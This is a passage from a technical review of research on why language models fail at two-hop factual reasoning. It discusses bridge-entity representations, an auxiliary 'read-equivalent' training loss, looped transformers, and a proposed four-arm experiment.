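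Shi compared Qwen 2.5 7B's vector at "the country of citizenship of" the person with the original model's vectors for the old and new countries. At layer 24, it was closer to the new country's vector in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38% afterwards. Accuracy after fine-tuning was between 21 and 28%, depending on the training method, and rose to about 55% when Shi replaced this vector with the original model's vector for the new country. Using the vector for the old country or an unrelated one instead gave at most 20% accuracy. This result is more convincing than the back-patching rates of Biran and colleagues because they made no such comparison.

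Shi then built the correction into training. Let $h_t(d)$ be the vector after layer $t$ at the end of a description $d$, such as "Nadia's favourite programming language". Let $e_t$ be the vector that the original model forms at the same layer for the entity itself, in the sentence "This is about Scala". The additional loss is

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}$$

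It is zero when the description produces the same vector as the name. A further term, $L_{\text{keep}}$, holds the vectors for other people in place, so that the model doesn't come to treat Scala as everyone's favourite. The total is

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + 3\,(L_{\text{read}} + L_{\text{keep}})$$

For Llama 3 8B, $t$ is 18, the layer by which the model has finished collecting the bridge. Shi calls this read-equivalent writing and tested it on 1,380 semi-synthetic questions from the benchmark of Balesni and colleagues:

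| Llama 3 8B | Direct two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.17 |
| With the input embedding as the target | 0.17 |
| With the output token as the target | 0.22 |
| Read-equivalent writing | 0.49 |
| Ceiling (the question names the real entity) | 0.67 |

The third and fourth rows use the two auxiliary losses described above. Shi applied them to the same descriptions, and at the same layer and position, as the new loss, so the difference in results comes mainly from the target. These rows also avoid the original test's weakness, which was that the model hadn't learned to identify the bridge entity in the test questions. The form of the bridge therefore explains much of the failure on these questions, although the gap between 0.49 and 0.67 remains unexplained.

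In all of these questions, the model already knew the second hop, whereas for Russ and Hay it has to learn both facts. Shi's experiments on altered facts include cases in which both facts were new, and the model trained with the method answered 85 to 89% of them correctly. These scores don't show that the model used the bridge, because the final answers were also newly trained, and ordinary fine-tuning already scores 81 to 89% on questions with newly trained answers.

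The method could be adapted to Russ and Hay. The original model has no information about Hay's birthplace, but it forms a vector for the word "Hay", and the birthplace stage trains the upper layers to respond to such vectors. One could therefore add $L_{\text{read}}$ to the marriage stage, with "Russ's spouse" as the description and "This is about Hay" as the source of the target. The loss could apply at layer 18 even if only layers 3 to 10 are trainable, because the gradient passes back through the frozen layers in between.

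### When both facts are new

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to learn both of the facts they had to combine. They call the difference between recalling facts and reasoning with them the Knowing–Using Gap. The facts came from biomedical and academic databases, and the models knew at most 6% of them beforehand. For example, a model learned which protein an embryo expresses and which drug targets that protein, and then had to name the drug from a description that mentioned only the embryo.

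Llama 3.1 8B recalled 98.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 18.2% of the two-hop questions. Dai and colleagues then copied the vector at the first entity's name ("embryo") from one layer to another within the same question. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 45.8%. Across six models and both databases, it rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The most useful vectors came from early or late layers, and they helped when inserted in the middle layers but not in late ones.

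They conclude that the model has the necessary information but doesn't deliver it to the layers that do the reasoning. This is the best evidence of its kind for two new facts, but it has three weaknesses:

- The figures are an upper limit, since they depend on choosing the layers that worked best. As a control, inserting vectors from unrelated facts raised accuracy in Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 7.8% to 15.0%, compared with 44.0% for the right vectors.
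- The vectors came from the first entity, which corresponds to Russ, so the insertion may have helped with the first hop rather than the second.
- In at least part of the study, each fact had its own training run. A model can then get some answers right just by repeating something it has recently learned.

Dai and colleagues also turned the finding into a training method, which moves the first entity's vector at the model's halfway layer closer to its vector at the layer three-quarters of the way up. This nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in two small Qwen models and produced a relative gain of about 20% in two small Llama models. In the test by Shi, where the second fact was already known, the same method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 11% against 30% in Llama 3 8B. But it also erased most of that model's unrelated knowledge, so the low score may reflect general damage.

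A theoretical result suggests a simpler way to bring the two forms of "Hay" together. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved for a simplified transformer with one attention block that if two entities share one property, training can give them similar vectors, so that a further property learned for one carries over to the other. This applies to two-hop reasoning if the training data contains "identity bridges", which pair an entity with itself. "Russ → Hay" and "Hay → Hay" then give Russ and Hay a shared property, and the birthplace learned for Hay carries over to Russ.

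In this analysis, the transfer works if the model learns the shared property first and fails if it learns the birthplace first. The staged experiment did teach the marriages before the birthplaces, at least in the first cycle, but its examples don't include identity bridges. Adding questions such as "Who is Hay?" with the answer "Hay" to the marriage stage would take little extra work. It may or may not work in Llama 3 8B, although Xu and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights agree qualitatively with the theory.

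### Models that reuse the same layers

A looped transformer runs the same stack of layers several times and feeds the output of each pass into the next. Every fact is available in every pass, so the order of the layers that store the facts doesn't matter as long as each hop gets its own pass. If layer order were the only obstacle to two-hop reasoning, looping should make such reasoning work.

Wang and colleagues had recommended sharing memory across layers on the basis of their own failures, and doing so helps models combine facts a great deal. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), four-layer models learned 40,000 facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-hop training question. With a single pass through its layers, the model never learned to combine those facts with each other, and neither did an ordinary 8-layer model. With two passes it learned to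 combine some of them, though only after thousands of epochs, and with four passes it learned faster. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper half of their model share its weights with the lower half, accuracy on questions using only such facts rose from almost zero to 84%. On real facts from Wikidata, accuracy was 66%.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *DiscoLoop*. They gave a looped model, which went through its layers twice, 5,000 facts about each of two separate sets of 500 entities. The two-hop training questions covered only the first set. The model recalled every individual fact after one pass. It answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first set but only 8.3% of those about the second. Kohli and colleagues had held back a small share of the facts about one set of entities, so the entities in their test also appeared in two-hop training questions.

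The model hadn't failed to find the bridge entity. After the first pass, the output head gave it a probability of essentially 1 in both sets. But the vector itself had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the bridge's input embedding, which is the form in which the model had learned to look up facts about it. Fu and colleagues moved the vector towards that embedding between the two passes, without any further training:

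$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\hat{E}_b$$

Here $b$ is the entity to which the output head gives the highest probability, and $\hat{E}_b$ is its normalised input embedding. Accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and accuracy on both sets was close to 100% with $\alpha$ around 0.5.

This is the clearest demonstration that a mismatch in the bridge entity's form can cause the failure by itself. Every fact was available at both steps, the bridge entity was easy to decode, and correcting its form solved the problem. Decoding "Hay" with an output head therefore doesn't establish that a second lookup can use it. However, the model was very small, was trained from scratch, and used one token for each entity and relation.

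The result is compatible with Shi's finding that moving the bridge towards its input embedding didn't help, because the second lookup happens in different layers in the two kinds of model. In a looped model, it starts again at the first layer, which normally receives input embeddings, whereas in an ordinary model it happens in higher layers, which receive vectors that many earlier layers have already processed. In both cases, the useful target is the form in which the second lookup normally receives the entity.

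Sharing weights doesn't ensure that each pass performs the same operation, because the same weights can do different things when they receive different internal states (*Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, 2026). *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) finds that a weight-sharing model that has learned to combine facts may not extend this ability to new facts as expected.

### Testing order and form together

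If both order and form are obstacles, correcting either one alone will fail. The staged experiment corrected the order but did nothing about the form. A better design would combine two choices: whether the marriages are in the lower or the upper range, and whether their training includes a loss like $L_{\text{read}}$. This gives four arms, which could be interpreted as follows:

| Arms in which two-hop accuracy rises | Likely explanation |
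|---|---|
| Only the right order with the additional loss | Order and form are both obstacles |
| Both orders, but only with the additional loss | Form is an obstacle, and order isn't |
| The right order, with or without the additional loss | Order was the main obstacle, and the original ranges or training data were unsuitable |
| None | Another obstacle remains, or one of the corrections didn't work |

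When the marriages are in layers 21 to 32, a loss at layer 18 can't affect them, because nothing below layer 21 changes. The best place for the loss is therefore the last layer of whichever range learns the marriages. The loss should cover all 693 marriages, since the auxiliary losses of Balesni and colleagues didn't carry over to triplets without two-hop training questions.

Before interpreting a failure in all four arms, the experimenter should measure $L_{\text{read}}$ on the test questions. If it is still high, the form of the bridge hasn't changed on those questions. If it is low, the experimenter can replace the vector at "Russ's spouse" with the one for "Hay" and see whether the model answers "Showing". If it doesn't, the problem lies in how the model learned the birthplace, and the natural next step would be to train the upper layers directly on internal vectors, as Zhang and colleagues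 did.
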